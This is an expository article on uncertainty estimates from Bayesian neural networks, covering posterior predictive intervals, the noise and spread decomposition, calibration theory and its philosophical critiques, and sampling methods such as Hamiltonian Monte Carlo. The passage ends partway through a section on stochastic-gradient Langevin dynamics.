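# Error bars from Bayesian neural networks: when a narrow interval means a reliable prediction, and when it misleads

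## What the error bars are and how they are computed

In a Bayesian neural network, each weight, one of the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes, has a probability distribution instead of a single value. The network gives many predictions for each input, where an ordinary network gives only one. Each prediction comes from a different setting of the weights that is plausible given the training data, and the spread of the predictions becomes an error bar.

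Such error bars matter when someone has to act on a prediction. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) describes a classifier that is 95% confident in the wrong class. Its user may never question the answer, but a report of high uncertainty would give someone the chance to step in. Physicists have long had a stricter standard. In *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) regard a result without a reliable uncertainty estimate as scientifically incomplete.

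### Weights, prior, likelihood and posterior

*Bayesian Neural Networks*, a set of online teaching notes, uses a network with only two weights, $f(x) = w_1 \tanh(w_2 x)$, where tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. The weight $w_1$ sets the height of the curve and $w_2$ its steepness. Practical networks have far more weights, but choosing the weights still determines the function.

Conventional training searches for the one setting of the network's weights that best fits the training data. When data are limited, many other settings fit nearly as well but can give quite different predictions at inputs far from any training example. The Bayesian approach keeps all of these settings and uses a prior and a likelihood to assign a probability to each.

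The prior, $p(w)$, is a probability distribution over the weights. The modeller chooses it before looking at the data, usually as a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on zero, which makes very large weights improbable. The choice is awkward because few people have prior beliefs about individual weights. In his University of Toronto thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, Neal (1994) conceded that such a prior "has no obvious relation to our prior knowledge".

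The likelihood, $p(D \mid w)$, is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the outcomes in the training data $D$. In regression, where the outcome is a number, modellers usually assume that each outcome equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise with some standard deviation σ. Weights whose outputs miss the observed values by many multiples of σ then have a tiny likelihood. Bayes' theorem combines the two:

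$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability distribution over the weights given the training data. The denominator is the likelihood averaged over the prior, a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can calculate this constant exactly for a network of useful size, so practical methods either approximate the posterior or draw samples from it.

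Smith and Gal (2018) point out in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* that, with a Gaussian prior, minimising the usual training error plus a penalty on large weights leads to a peak of the posterior. Ordinary training therefore finds the location of one peak but gives no information about its width.

### Averaging over the posterior

A user cares about an outcome $y_*$ at a new input $x_*$, and seldom about the weights. The posterior predictive distribution supplies the probabilities for that outcome:

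$$p(y_* \mid x_*, D) = \int p(y_* \mid x_*, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw$$

Each setting of the weights gives a distribution of possible outcomes, and the integral averages these distributions, counting each in proportion to its posterior probability. Using only the best-fitting weights would ignore the uncertainty about the weights and would generally give too narrow a distribution.

The integral runs over as many dimensions as the network has weights, so practitioners estimate it. They draw $T$ settings $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(T)}$ from the posterior, run the network once with each, and average:

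$$p(y_* \mid x_*, D) \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y_* \mid x_*, w^{(t)})$$

The mean of the sampled networks' predictions is the model average. Neal noted in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics* that this estimate remains valid even if each draw depends on the one before, though it may then take more draws to reach the same accuracy. There are several methods for drawing the samples, most of them approximate, and the choice of method affects the width of the error bar.

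The error bar has to be computed from the network's outputs, because uncertainty about weights and uncertainty about predictions can differ greatly. In the two-weight network above, reversing the sign of both weights does not change the function. The posterior therefore has two peaks far apart in weight space, and the networks at those peaks make identical predictions.

### Splitting the variance into noise and spread

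The posterior predictive distribution can be wide because the outcomes themselves vary or because the sampled networks predict them differently. A short calculation separates these two causes.

Suppose that at a given input each sampled network $t$ returns a mean $\mu_t$ and a noise variance $\sigma_t^2$. To draw an outcome from the posterior predictive distribution, pick one of the networks at random, then draw a value with that network's mean and variance. For any one network the average of $y^2$ is $\sigma_t^2 + \mu_t^2$. Over all the networks, the average of $y^2$ is the mean of the $\sigma_t^2$ plus the mean of the $\mu_t^2$. A variance is the average of the square minus the square of the average, and the average here is the model average, $\bar\mu$. Hence

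$$\mathrm{Var}(y_*) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \sigma_t^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mu_t^2 - \bar\mu^2}_{\text{spread}}$$

The noise term, called aleatoric uncertainty, is the mean of the networks' predicted variances. It measures the variation in outcomes that each network predicts even if its weights are right. The spread term, called epistemic uncertainty, is the variance of the networks' predicted means, and it measures how much the sampled networks disagree. More data normally shrink the spread by ruling out settings of the weights, but the noise stays. The two terms add up to the total variance, by what statisticians call the law of total variance. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, suggest taking square roots at the end, because a variance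 has squared units and a standard deviation has the units of the outcome.

The noise variance need not be a fixed constant. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, gave each network a second output for it and trained both outputs together, minimising for each data point

$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2$$

A larger σ² reduces the penalty for a wrong prediction but increases the logarithmic term. The best value matches the typical squared error at similar inputs, so the data don't need noise labels. When Kendall and Gal applied the method to street scenes, the noise was high along object edges and for distant objects. The spread was high in visually difficult areas. In one image, the network missed a footpath, and the spread was high there but the noise was not.

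Depeweg and colleagues ran a cleaner test by controlling both the noise and the density of the data. They generated 750 points in three clusters along a line, with noise that varied along it. The spread was largest in the sparsely sampled gaps between the clusters. The total uncertainty did not show those gaps because the varying noise masked them.

Whether variation counts as noise depends on the model. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention, since the same variation can be noise under one choice of inputs and learnable under another. Haußmann and colleagues give the example of a die roll, which is random only for a model that leaves out the details of the throw. Likewise, if a network predicts a building's electricity use without temperature as an input, the extra demand on cold days counts as noise.

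### An interval for the function and an interval for a new observation

The two terms lead to two different intervals, which are easy to confuse. For example, five sampled networks might predict 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 for the same input, each with a noise standard deviation of 0.5.

The model average is 10.0. The squared differences from it are 0.04, 0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.04, which add up to 0.10, and dividing by five gives a variance of 0.02. The spread, as a standard deviation, is the square root of that, 0.14. The noise variance is 0.25 for every network, so its mean is also 0.25. The total variance is then 0.27, and the total standard deviation 0.52. (Adding the standard deviations directly would give 0.64, which is wrong. Only variances add.)

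If the distributions are roughly bell-shaped, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations to either side. That gives:

- for the underlying function, 10.0 ± 0.28, or 9.72 to 10.28
- for a new observation, 10.0 ± 1.02, or 8.98 to 11.02

The underlying function here means the average outcome at this input, or the mean of many repeated measurements. Only uncertainty about the weights affects the estimate of it, so its interval uses the spread alone. A single new measurement also contains noise, so its interval has to use the total. Five networks are too few for serious work, but the arithmetic is the same with five hundred. Dividing by four instead of five, a common correction for small samples, would raise the spread to 0.16.

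The function interval, 9.72 to 10.28, is much too narrow to be a 95% interval for the next measurement. Even if every assumption of the model held, it would contain only about 41% of new measurements. More data would lower that percentage, because the function interval shrinks towards zero as the networks' predictions converge. The interval for a new observation can never be narrower than ±0.98, the width due to noise. The two intervals are nearly equal only when the networks' disagreement is much larger than the noise. If the five networks had predicted 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 with the same noise, the function interval would be ±2.77 and the interval for a new observation would be ±2.94.

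Haußmann and colleagues write that uncertainty about inferred quantities and uncertainty about future observations are "often conflated". This confusion extends well beyond neural networks. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues report three preregistered, randomised experiments on how people read scientific findings. They found that even experts confuse the precision of an estimate with the variability of individual outcomes, and that the usual emphasis on precision can leave readers with sizable misperceptions.

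A user of a Bayesian neural network should therefore check whether a plot or software package reports the interval for a new observation or the one for the underlying function. Haußmann and colleagues stress that the interval for a new observation has a practical advantage, because anyone can wait for the observation and see whether it falls inside. The underlying function usually can't be observed.

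### Class probabilities instead of numbers

In classification, each sampled network gives a probability for each class, and the standard measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a set of class probabilities $p_c$ the entropy is $H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$. With logarithms to base 2 and two classes, it runs from zero bits, when one class is certain, to one bit, when each has a probability of 50%.

The entropy of the model average is the predictive entropy, which measures total uncertainty. The average of the sampled networks' separate entropies corresponds to the noise. Subtracting it from the predictive entropy leaves the mutual information between the outcome and the weights, which corresponds to the spread:

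$$I(y_*, w) = H\big[\bar p\,\big] - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H\big[p_t\big]$$

This is also how much information about the weights we would expect to gain from learning the true label. The next table lists the values, in bits, for three sets of sampled networks with the same model average.

| Probability of class A in the sampled networks | Model average | Predictive entropy | Mean entropy (noise) | Mutual information (spread) |
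|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% in all of them | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 20% in half, 80% in half | 50% | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 0% in half, 100% in half | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A user who saw only the model average could not tell the rows apart, although they call for different responses. In the top row, every network predicts even odds. Smith and Gal give the examples of a coin flip, where 50% is the best possible prediction however much data the network has seen, and a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. In the bottom row, every network predicts an outcome with certainty and half of them must be wrong, so a label at this input would be quite informative.

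*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) used this to choose which examples to label next, picking inputs for which individual parameter settings give confident but conflicting predictions. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019) used the method to classify galaxies by shape, choosing the images whose labels the network would learn most from.

Mutual information can also expose disagreement in regression that the variance split misses. Suppose one sampled network predicts an outcome close to either 9 or 11, with equal chances, and another predicts a single broad hump centred on 10 with the same variance. Their means are equal, so the variance of the means is zero, even though the predicted distributions differ. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) makes the general point that the variance split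 is exact but summarises each distribution by its mean and variance alone.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites findings that existing estimates of mutual information become nearly useless when the noise is substantial, and that mutual information does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance. For example, if the sampled probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, which is one way to represent knowing nothing, the mutual information is about 0.28 bits, far below the 1 bit in the table's bottom row. The paper instead uses a variance for each class. Smith and Gal had already shown that the variance of the sampled probabilities is, up to a constant factor, the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information, so the two measures often rank inputs similarly.

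### Where the idea came from

Bayesian error bars for neural networks date from the early 1990s. *Bayesian Back-Propagation* (Buntine and Weigend, 1991) presented approximate Bayesian methods for networks, including error bars on predictions. *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (MacKay, 1992) put error bars on both the weights and the network's output. MacKay's method finds a peak of the posterior over the weights and fits a Gaussian there. If the peak is sharp, the data constrain the weights tightly, and the error bar on the output is narrow unless the output is very sensitive to small changes in the weights.

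MacKay soon plotted the disagreement between networks directly. *Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition* describes a winning entry in a 1993 contest to predict a building's energy use, and shows the predictions of nine separately trained networks beside their mean. The organisers had not asked for error bars, but MacKay saw the differences among the nine curves as a reason to report uncertainty.

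Neal replaced the Gaussian fit with sampling. *Bayesian Training of Backpropagation Networks by the Hybrid Monte Carlo Method* (1992) showed that sampling could approximate the true predictive distribution as closely as desired, given enough computation. For *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics* (1993), Neal trained a small network on 200 examples to predict the position of a robot arm. One run took about four hours on a computer of the time. Neal then plotted the predictions of fifty sampled networks over a grid of inputs, and they varied more outside the region covered by the training data.

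In that early plot, the sampled networks behave as users of these error bars hope, agreeing where they have learned enough and disagreeing where they have not. The formulas do not guarantee this, because they use only the sampled networks' outputs. The five networks in the worked example give ±0.28 whether the true average is 10 or 14. The claim that a narrow interval marks a reliable prediction therefore has to be tested against real outcomes.

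## When a narrow interval does indicate a reliable prediction

The width of a Bayesian interval provably matches the size of the error when the network, the prior and the noise model describe exactly how the data arose and the posterior is exact. Real problems rarely meet these conditions, but the short proof shows what a user assumes when relying on a narrow interval.

### Why the spread equals the expected squared error

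Suppose a computer program draws weights $w^*$ at random from the prior, and the network with those weights is the true function. The program then generates training data $D$ from the likelihood by adding noise to this network's outputs. An analyst sees $D$ but not $w^*$.

If we run the program very many times and keep only the runs that produced this same $D$, then by Bayes' theorem the true weights in those runs follow the posterior, $p(w \mid D)$. The true weights therefore have the same distribution as the weights of a network sampled from the posterior.

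Let $f(x, w)$ be the network's output at input $x$, and let $\bar f(x)$ be the model average over the exact posterior. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x,w^*) - \bar f(x))^2 \mid D\big] = \mathrm{Var}\big[f(x,w) \mid D\big]$$

The left-hand side is the expected squared error of the model average, and the right-hand side is the spread. Each is the average squared distance between a draw from the posterior and the mean of such draws, so the two are equal.

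The same argument shows that any interval holding 90% of the posterior probability for $f(x,w)$ contains the true value with 90% probability, because the true weights follow the posterior distribution. The argument also extends to a new observation, because the noise enters the prediction and the outcome in the same way. The total variance then equals the expected squared error of the prediction.

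These results hold for each dataset and each input separately, so the guarantee still applies if a user selects only the narrow intervals. At each input, the root-mean-square error equals the spread, measured as a standard deviation, whether that is 0.1 or 2. A method that was right only on average over all inputs could give intervals that are too narrow at some inputs and too wide at others.

*Bayes is calibrated by construction*, part of the documentation for the Bayesian software package Stan, explains the result in terms of ranks. If the true value is one more draw from the posterior, it is equally likely to have any rank among the sampled values. With five sampled networks, there are six possible ranks, and two of them, the lowest and the highest, are outside the networks' range. So even under ideal conditions, the range of five networks misses the true value a third of the time. With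 nineteen networks, it would miss 10% of the time.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof uses four assumptions:

- The prior is right, so the true function came from the distribution that the prior describes.
- The likelihood is right, so the network can represent the true function, and the noise has the assumed form and size.
- The posterior is exact, and the sampled networks really come from it.
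- The relation of outcome to input is the same in use as in training.

The identity holds at any input $x$, even one far from the training inputs, because a correct prior is correct there too. In practice, the prior is hardest to defend at such inputs, where no data can make up for a poor choice.

No real-world process generates functions by drawing a network's weights from a Gaussian distribution. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, point out that most statisticians do not believe their models are true, so their honest prior probability for the whole set of parameter values would be zero instead of one. Gelman and Shalizi see the prior as closer to a regularisation device, which stabilises estimates by making them less sensitive to the data. This describes the usual Gaussian prior on weights well, but a prior chosen for stability does not meet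 the first condition on the list.

### The guarantee is an average over possible truths

The 90% coverage in the proof is an average over runs, and the program picked a new truth for each run. Coverage may be far from 90% for the single truth behind a user's data.

In a simple example, the only unknown is a number θ, whose prior is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The single observation, $y$, equals θ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. The prior and the observation are equally precise, so the posterior mean is halfway between the prior mean and $y$, at $y/2$. The posterior variance is 0.5, so the standard deviation is 0.71 and the 90% interval is $y/2 \pm 1.16$.

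If the true value is $\theta_0$ and the noise is $e$, the centre of the interval misses the true value by $(e - \theta_0)/2$. The interval therefore contains the true value whenever $e$ lies within 2.33 of $\theta_0$. If the true value is 0, the noise must fall between −2.33 and 2.33, which happens 98% of the time. If it is 3, the required range is 0.67 to 5.33, and the noise falls there only 25% of the time.

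| True value | Coverage of the 90% interval | Expected squared error | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 91% | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 63% | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 25% | 2.50 | 0.5 |

Averaged over the prior, coverage is exactly 90% and the expected squared error is exactly 0.5. Under this prior, about 68% of true values lie within 1 of zero, where coverage exceeds 90%, and only about one in 370 is more than 3 from zero. The interval has the same width in every row, so a user cannot tell from the width which row applies.

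More data reduce the dependence on the prior. With ten observations, the coverage for a true value of 3 rises to 78%, and with a hundred it reaches 89%. But this problem has only one parameter, while a neural network may have far more parameters than training examples.

Cella and Martin (2022), in *Valid inferential models for prediction in supervised learning problems*, set a standard for predictive probabilities that must hold whatever process produces the data. For any event and any level α, the cases where a method gives the event a probability of α or less and the event then happens should make up no more than a fraction α of all repetitions.

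Cella and Martin used two Bayesian methods to estimate the probability that the next value falls between 3 and 5, given five observations spread evenly between −5 and 5. One method assumed a normal distribution, and the other used a flexible mixture of normal distributions. Both violated the rule over a range of α. They also prove that no method that assigns a single probability to each event can always satisfy the rule, and they recommend lower and upper probabilities instead.

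Their standard is much stricter than coverage because it applies to every event a user might ask about. They accept that Bayesian prediction intervals often have roughly the right coverage, and that nobody claims Bayesian predictions meet the stricter standard. Still, their result shows that no prior can make predictive probabilities reliable whatever the truth is.

### Why the interval leaves out doubt about the model

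In the one-parameter problem, suppose the observation is 10. Under the model, observations have mean 0 and variance 2, so this one is about seven standard deviations from the mean, which is good reason to suspect the model. Yet the posterior interval is 5 ± 1.16, exactly as wide as it would be for an observation of 0. Its width measures uncertainty about θ assuming the model is right, and does not include the chance that the model is wrong.

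Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved a general theorem of this kind. A forecaster gives a probability of rain every day, knowing all the past outcomes. The forecaster is coherent, which means that the probabilities obey the laws of probability, so that no combination of bets at those odds is certain to lose. Someone then picks out a set of days to test the forecasts, using any rule that depends only on what was known before each day's outcome. Let $\pi_k$ be the average forecast on the chosen days up to day $k$, and $p_k$ the share of them on which it rained. If the rule keeps choosing days without end, then, with probability one under the forecaster's own distribution,

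$$p_k - \pi_k \to 0$$

The reason is that each forecast equals the forecaster's own expected value for the outcome, given the past. The difference between forecast and outcome therefore has mean zero for the forecaster, like the gain from a fair bet, and such differences average out over a long run. The same holds for intervals, so a forecaster who gives 75% intervals for the maximum temperature in Denver has to be certain that, in the long run, 75% of them will contain the actual temperature.

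Dawid shows how odd this certainty is. Suppose the temperature exceeds the forecaster's median on 80 of 100 days. Under the forecaster's distribution, the chance of 80 or more such days is less than one in a billion. A coherent forecaster must still give tomorrow's temperature a 50% chance of exceeding tomorrow's median, because that is how a median is defined. Any lesson from the past hundred days should already have gone into choosing it. Shifting the forecasts afterwards to match the record would be sensible, but it would make the forecaster incoherent.

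The theorem depends on feedback, and a network that is trained once and then used unchanged gets none. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that a coherent forecaster always expects to be calibrated when the outcomes of all earlier events are known, but that further conditions are needed when they are not. In the one-parameter problem, for example, a user who asks for θ a thousand times without collecting new data gets the same interval each time, so that user's coverage is either 100% or 0%, even though the expected coverage is still 90%. A neural network's errors at similar inputs are also correlated, though not perfectly.

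Passing a calibration test does not prove that the model is right. Dawid's example is a forecaster who assumes that every day has the same unknown chance of rain, independent of the day before. After $n$ days with $r$ rainy ones, this forecaster's probability of rain for the next day is $(r+1)/(n+2)$. If half of all days are rainy but rain follows rain 80% of the time, the forecasts settle at 50% and the forecaster looks well calibrated. Checking only the days that follow a rainy day would reveal the mistake, because it rains on 80% of them while the forecast is 50%.

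Dawid doubted that a coherent forecaster could avoid the problem by building its own track record into its forecasts. Oakes (1985) settled the question by showing that no forecasting rule is calibrated under every possible process. For instance, the weather could follow a rule that makes each day's chance of rain differ from the forecast.

Kadane, replying to Dawid in the same journal issue, defended the Bayesian position. Kadane argued that coherence only makes beliefs consistent with each other. A person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no others is coherent and will soon be proved wrong. Kadane thought it reasonable to be certain of calibration in the infinite long run, and no finite record can contradict a claim about a limit.

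This defence preserves coherence but makes it a weak recommendation. If a coherent person can be badly wrong about the weather, the coherence of a Bayesian network's intervals is no evidence that they are accurate. Dawid thought the difficulty disappears when the forecaster is a constructed system, such as a program for medical diagnosis. People use such a system only while it seems to work, and they change or discard it when its predictions conflict with reality. A Bayesian neural network is such a system, and its user has to be the one who doubts it.

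### The argument over Bayesian arrogance

Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, used this certainty to argue against Bayesianism as an account of rationality ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). In the paper's example, a Bayesian agent sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the whole sequence is periodic. The agent is open-minded, meaning that no finite run of digits settles its opinion for good.

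Such an agent can be fooled forever. A sequence can repeat a pattern until the agent gives periodicity a probability of at least one half, then break the pattern until the probability drops below one half. The data so far could still be the start of a longer repeating pattern, so the process can begin again. Belot proves that an open-minded agent fails on most sequences, in a topological sense of "most" that does not depend on any probability distribution. Yet the agent has to give the set of sequences on which it fails a probability of zero.

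Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* extends the result to forecasting. If it snows on exactly the days when the forecast probability is below 50%, any forecaster will be badly calibrated, and failures of this kind are again topologically typical. Belot says this creates no special problem for a pragmatic statistician. The argument is directed against the claim that rationality requires certainty of success.

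Defenders of Bayesian inference have answered in several ways. Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, argues that most of the worry disappears if we consider a large but finite number of observations instead of infinitely many. Elga (2016), in *Bayesian Humility*, drops countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities must add up to the probability that one of them occurs. Bayesians who reject this rule can admit that they might fail. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) replies that the resulting beliefs are deceptive rather than modest.

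Zaffora Blando shows in *Pride and Probability* that, for several natural classes of questions, convergence to the truth is also typical in Belot's topological sense, but that every sufficiently complex class contains questions for which it is not typical. Zaffora Blando also recalls the philosopher Brian Skyrms's 1984 answer that asking an agent why the truth could not lie in a set of probability zero misses the point. The probability in these theorems is the agent's own degree of belief, so the agent already believes that the truth lies outside that set.

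Skyrms's answer is sound for the agent, but it doesn't help someone else decide whether to adopt that agent's beliefs. Most of this dispute also concerns infinite sequences, but the practical difficulty can arise from a single observation, as it did with the value of 10.

### Checking the model from outside

Gelman and Shalizi describe the difficulty as a principal-agent problem, economists' term for a situation in which one party acts for another whose interests or knowledge differ. The agent is a fictional Bayesian who assumes that some setting of the parameters is exactly true and learns only by applying Bayes' theorem. The principal is the scientist, who knows better than to assume this. Joseph Doob proved that the agent's posterior will almost surely concentrate on the truth if the prior does not exclude it and the data are informative enough. When the prior does exclude the truth, the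 agent is just as certain that the posterior will concentrate on it. Adding a catch-all hypothesis for "none of the above" does not solve this, because it generally changes the posterior a great deal.

Gelman and Shalizi's remedy is a posterior predictive check. The analyst draws parameters from the posterior, simulates a dataset of the same size as the real one, and repeats this many times. If the real data look unlike the simulated data in some respect that matters, the model is wrong in that respect. In the one-parameter problem with an observation of 10, the simulated observations have mean 5 and variance 1.5, and only about one in 45,000 would reach 10. The check therefore reveals a problem that the interval's width did not. The evidence is weaker than a comparison with the prior would give, because the posterior has already shifted towards the observation, and Gelman and Shalizi acknowledge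 a debate over whether such checks are powerful enough.

They illustrate the method with a model of American voting that let the average Republican vote differ between states but assumed that income had the same effect in all of them. Plots of the survey data against the fitted curves showed that this assumption was wrong. When they let the effect of income vary by state, they found a much larger gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They did not find this difference through posterior probabilities, because the original model could not represent it.

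Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, agrees that a posterior only ranks the parameter values it is given and cannot show whether the best of them is any good, but disputes that checking has to be non-Bayesian. In a demonstration with 50 data points from a curved relationship, a straight line looked wrong, but a numerical check for curvature gave a probability of 0.116, too large to reject the line. A larger model with a curvature term clearly detected the curvature, with a 95% interval for that term of 0.20 to 0.26, well above zero.

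Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, also keep Bayesian inference central, but want its users to judge whether it can support conclusions about the real world. The disagreement is about what to call the check and how to finish it. Kruschke's larger model worked because someone looked at the plot and thought of adding a curve.

### Whether exact intervals narrow as data grow

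Even a user with the right model and an exact posterior may never get a narrow interval. But if the model has a fixed and modest number of parameters, the interval normally becomes narrow with more data. In the one-parameter problem, the 90% interval extends 1.16 to either side after one observation, 0.50 after ten and 0.16 after a hundred.

Belot reports a rule of thumb among statisticians that a prior which gives some probability to the neighbourhood of every possibility will lead to the truth if the number of parameters is finite, but may not if it is infinite. In 1963 the statistician David Freedman found an extreme case, a process with infinitely many possible outcomes. He showed that for any true hypothesis and any false one, some prior allows for the true one but still leads the posterior to concentrate on the false one.

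A neural network of fixed size has finitely many weights, but practitioners usually build larger networks when they have more data. Fisher and Marzouk (2025) studied networks that grow with the data in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* They chose a prior for which they could calculate the posterior predictive distribution exactly, because sampling errors could easily have obscured the results.

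Their trick was to make the prior on the inner weights discrete. They drew $J = 200{,}000$ settings of these weights from a Gaussian in advance and gave each the same prior probability. The weights of the final layer kept an ordinary Gaussian prior. Once the inner weights are fixed, the output is a linear function of the final-layer weights, and Bayesian linear regression gives an exact Gaussian prediction with some mean $m_j$ and variance $s_j^2$. The full prediction is a mixture of these Gaussians:

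$$p(y_* \mid x_*, D) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} P(\Theta_j \mid D)\,\mathcal{N}(y_*;\, m_j, s_j^2)$$

Here $\Theta_j$ is the $j$th setting of the inner weights. Its posterior probability is proportional to the likelihood of the training data under that setting, averaged over the possible final layers.

This mixture often had several peaks. Different inner weights explained the training data about equally well but gave different predictions at a new input. With 10 input variables, up to 98% of the candidate settings contributed noticeably in some experiments. With more input variables, and about as many training examples as final-layer weights, often only one did.

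The variance identity holds for a distribution of any shape, but the usual conversion from a standard deviation to an interval assumes a single bell curve. Suppose half the probability lies close to 8 and half close to 12. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is about 2, but the outcome is hardly ever near 10. Two short intervals would describe this prediction better than one long one. An approximation that found only the peak at 8 would give a narrow interval that misses the outcome half the time.

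Fisher and Marzouk then increased the number of training examples, the number of input variables and the width of the final layer together, in fixed proportion. Under the discretised Gaussian prior, the variance of the predictions did tend to shrink. They warn that this may have happened because the prior contained only 200,000 candidate settings. Larger datasets separate the candidates more sharply, so one may stand out only because equally good settings were not included.

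To get around this, they constructed 1,000 settings of the inner weights designed to explain the training data as well as possible. All the settings fit the data equally well but disagreed at new inputs. With a prior on these settings, the predictive distribution did not narrow as the dataset and network grew together, and its variance increased in the cases they summarise.

This may be because the number of ways to fit the data grows faster than the data. One of their networks has 100 input variables and 170 final-layer weights, which makes 17,170 weights in all, and is trained on 70 examples. Doubling the inputs, final-layer weights and examples gives 68,340 weights for 140 examples, so the number of weights per example almost doubles, from 245 to 488.

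Fisher and Marzouk used the training outcomes to construct the 1,000 settings, so a modeller could not have written down their second prior beforehand. The formula behind the construction is partly a conjecture, which they checked numerically, and they used small two-layer networks and synthetic data. However, the constructed weights were only slightly more spread out than under the usual Gaussian prior, so inference with an ordinary prior could plausibly reach similar settings. The experiments are good evidence that exact intervals can stay wide in large networks, but they do not show how often this happens in practice.

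A wide interval of this kind would be justified if the assumptions of the proof hold, because the identity then guarantees that the expected error is just as large, however much data went into training. A very narrow interval from a network with hundreds of weights per training example therefore needs an explanation. The prior may contain strong and correct information, or the data may happen to determine the prediction at that input. The interval may also be narrow because the computation explored only one of several peaks, which Fisher and Marzouk expect of approximations that fit a single peak.

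## How the sampling method changes the width of the interval

Intervals can differ greatly in width depending on the method used to approximate the posterior, even when the network, data, prior and noise model are the same. The exact posterior would always give the same interval, but each approximation has its own errors. Some methods make the interval too narrow, others make it too wide, and one common method does either, depending on the input.

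### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

The sampler that Neal applied to neural networks in 1992 now goes by the name Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). It treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape with height

$$U(w) = -\log p(D \mid w) - \log p(w)$$

Low ground corresponds to high posterior probability. The constant $p(D)$ would only raise or lower the whole landscape, so the sampler does not need it. Each new sample takes three steps:

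1. Draw a random momentum $m$ for the particle from a Gaussian.
2. Simulate the particle's motion in many small time steps. Each one requires the slope of the landscape, calculated from the entire training set.
3. Compare the total energy, $H = U + \tfrac{1}{2}|m|^2$, at the start and the end. Perfect simulation would leave it unchanged. Accept the new position with probability $\min(1, e^{H_{\text{start}} - H_{\text{end}}})$, and otherwise count the old position again.

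The third step corrects the simulation's errors, so the sampled weights follow the exact posterior if the chain of samples is long enough. In practice the chain may be too short. If it stays near one peak of the posterior, the interval reflects only the disagreement among networks near that peak, so it is too narrow.

In 2021, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC on modern networks, using 512 of Google's TPU processors. Their main test used 40,960 training images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each sample took 70,248 time steps and about an hour. They ran three chains from different random starts, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240, which gave 720 networks. The whole run took the equivalent of about 60 million passes through the training data. They intended it as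 a yardstick for methods that need less computation, not as a practical method.

R-hat measures whether the chains agree by comparing the variance of all their samples pooled together with the average variance inside each chain. If every chain has explored the same region, the two variances are about equal and R-hat is close to 1. For the predicted class probabilities on test images, about 91% of the R-hat values were below 1.1. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, 98% were. For the weights themselves, most values were small but some were very large, so the chains had settled in different parts of weight space.

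Chains with different weights can still make the same predictions, as in the two-weight network when both signs were reversed. But here the predictions also differed in some places, and even chains that agree may all have missed the same region of the posterior.

Using HMC does not guarantee that an interval is wide enough. Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, fitted networks to 500 noisy points from a wavy curve. HMC predicted the curve more accurately than an approximation that needed less computation, but its intervals for the curve were too narrow and contained the curve less often than the approximation's did. Sheinkman and Wade suspect that the chains explored the posterior poorly. Their prior also favoured noise much smaller than the noise in the data, which could narrow the intervals even with perfect sampling.

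### Sampling with small batches of data

Calculating the slope from the whole training set is the main expense of HMC. Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics estimates it from a small random batch instead, takes a step downhill, and adds random noise:

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\tilde\nabla U(w) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\xi$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the step size, $\tilde\nabla U$ is the estimated slope of $U$, and $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise. The added noise stops the weights from settling at a minimum of $U$. With very small steps, the weights visited follow the posterior.

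Real steps are not that small, and there is no accept-or-reject step to correct the error. The estimated slope also brings in extra noise of its own. Both effects widen the distribution, as a case with one weight and a Gaussian posterior of variance 1 shows. If the slope estimate has variance $v$, the samples settle into a distribution with variance

$$\frac{1 + \epsilon v/4}{1 - \epsilon/4}$$

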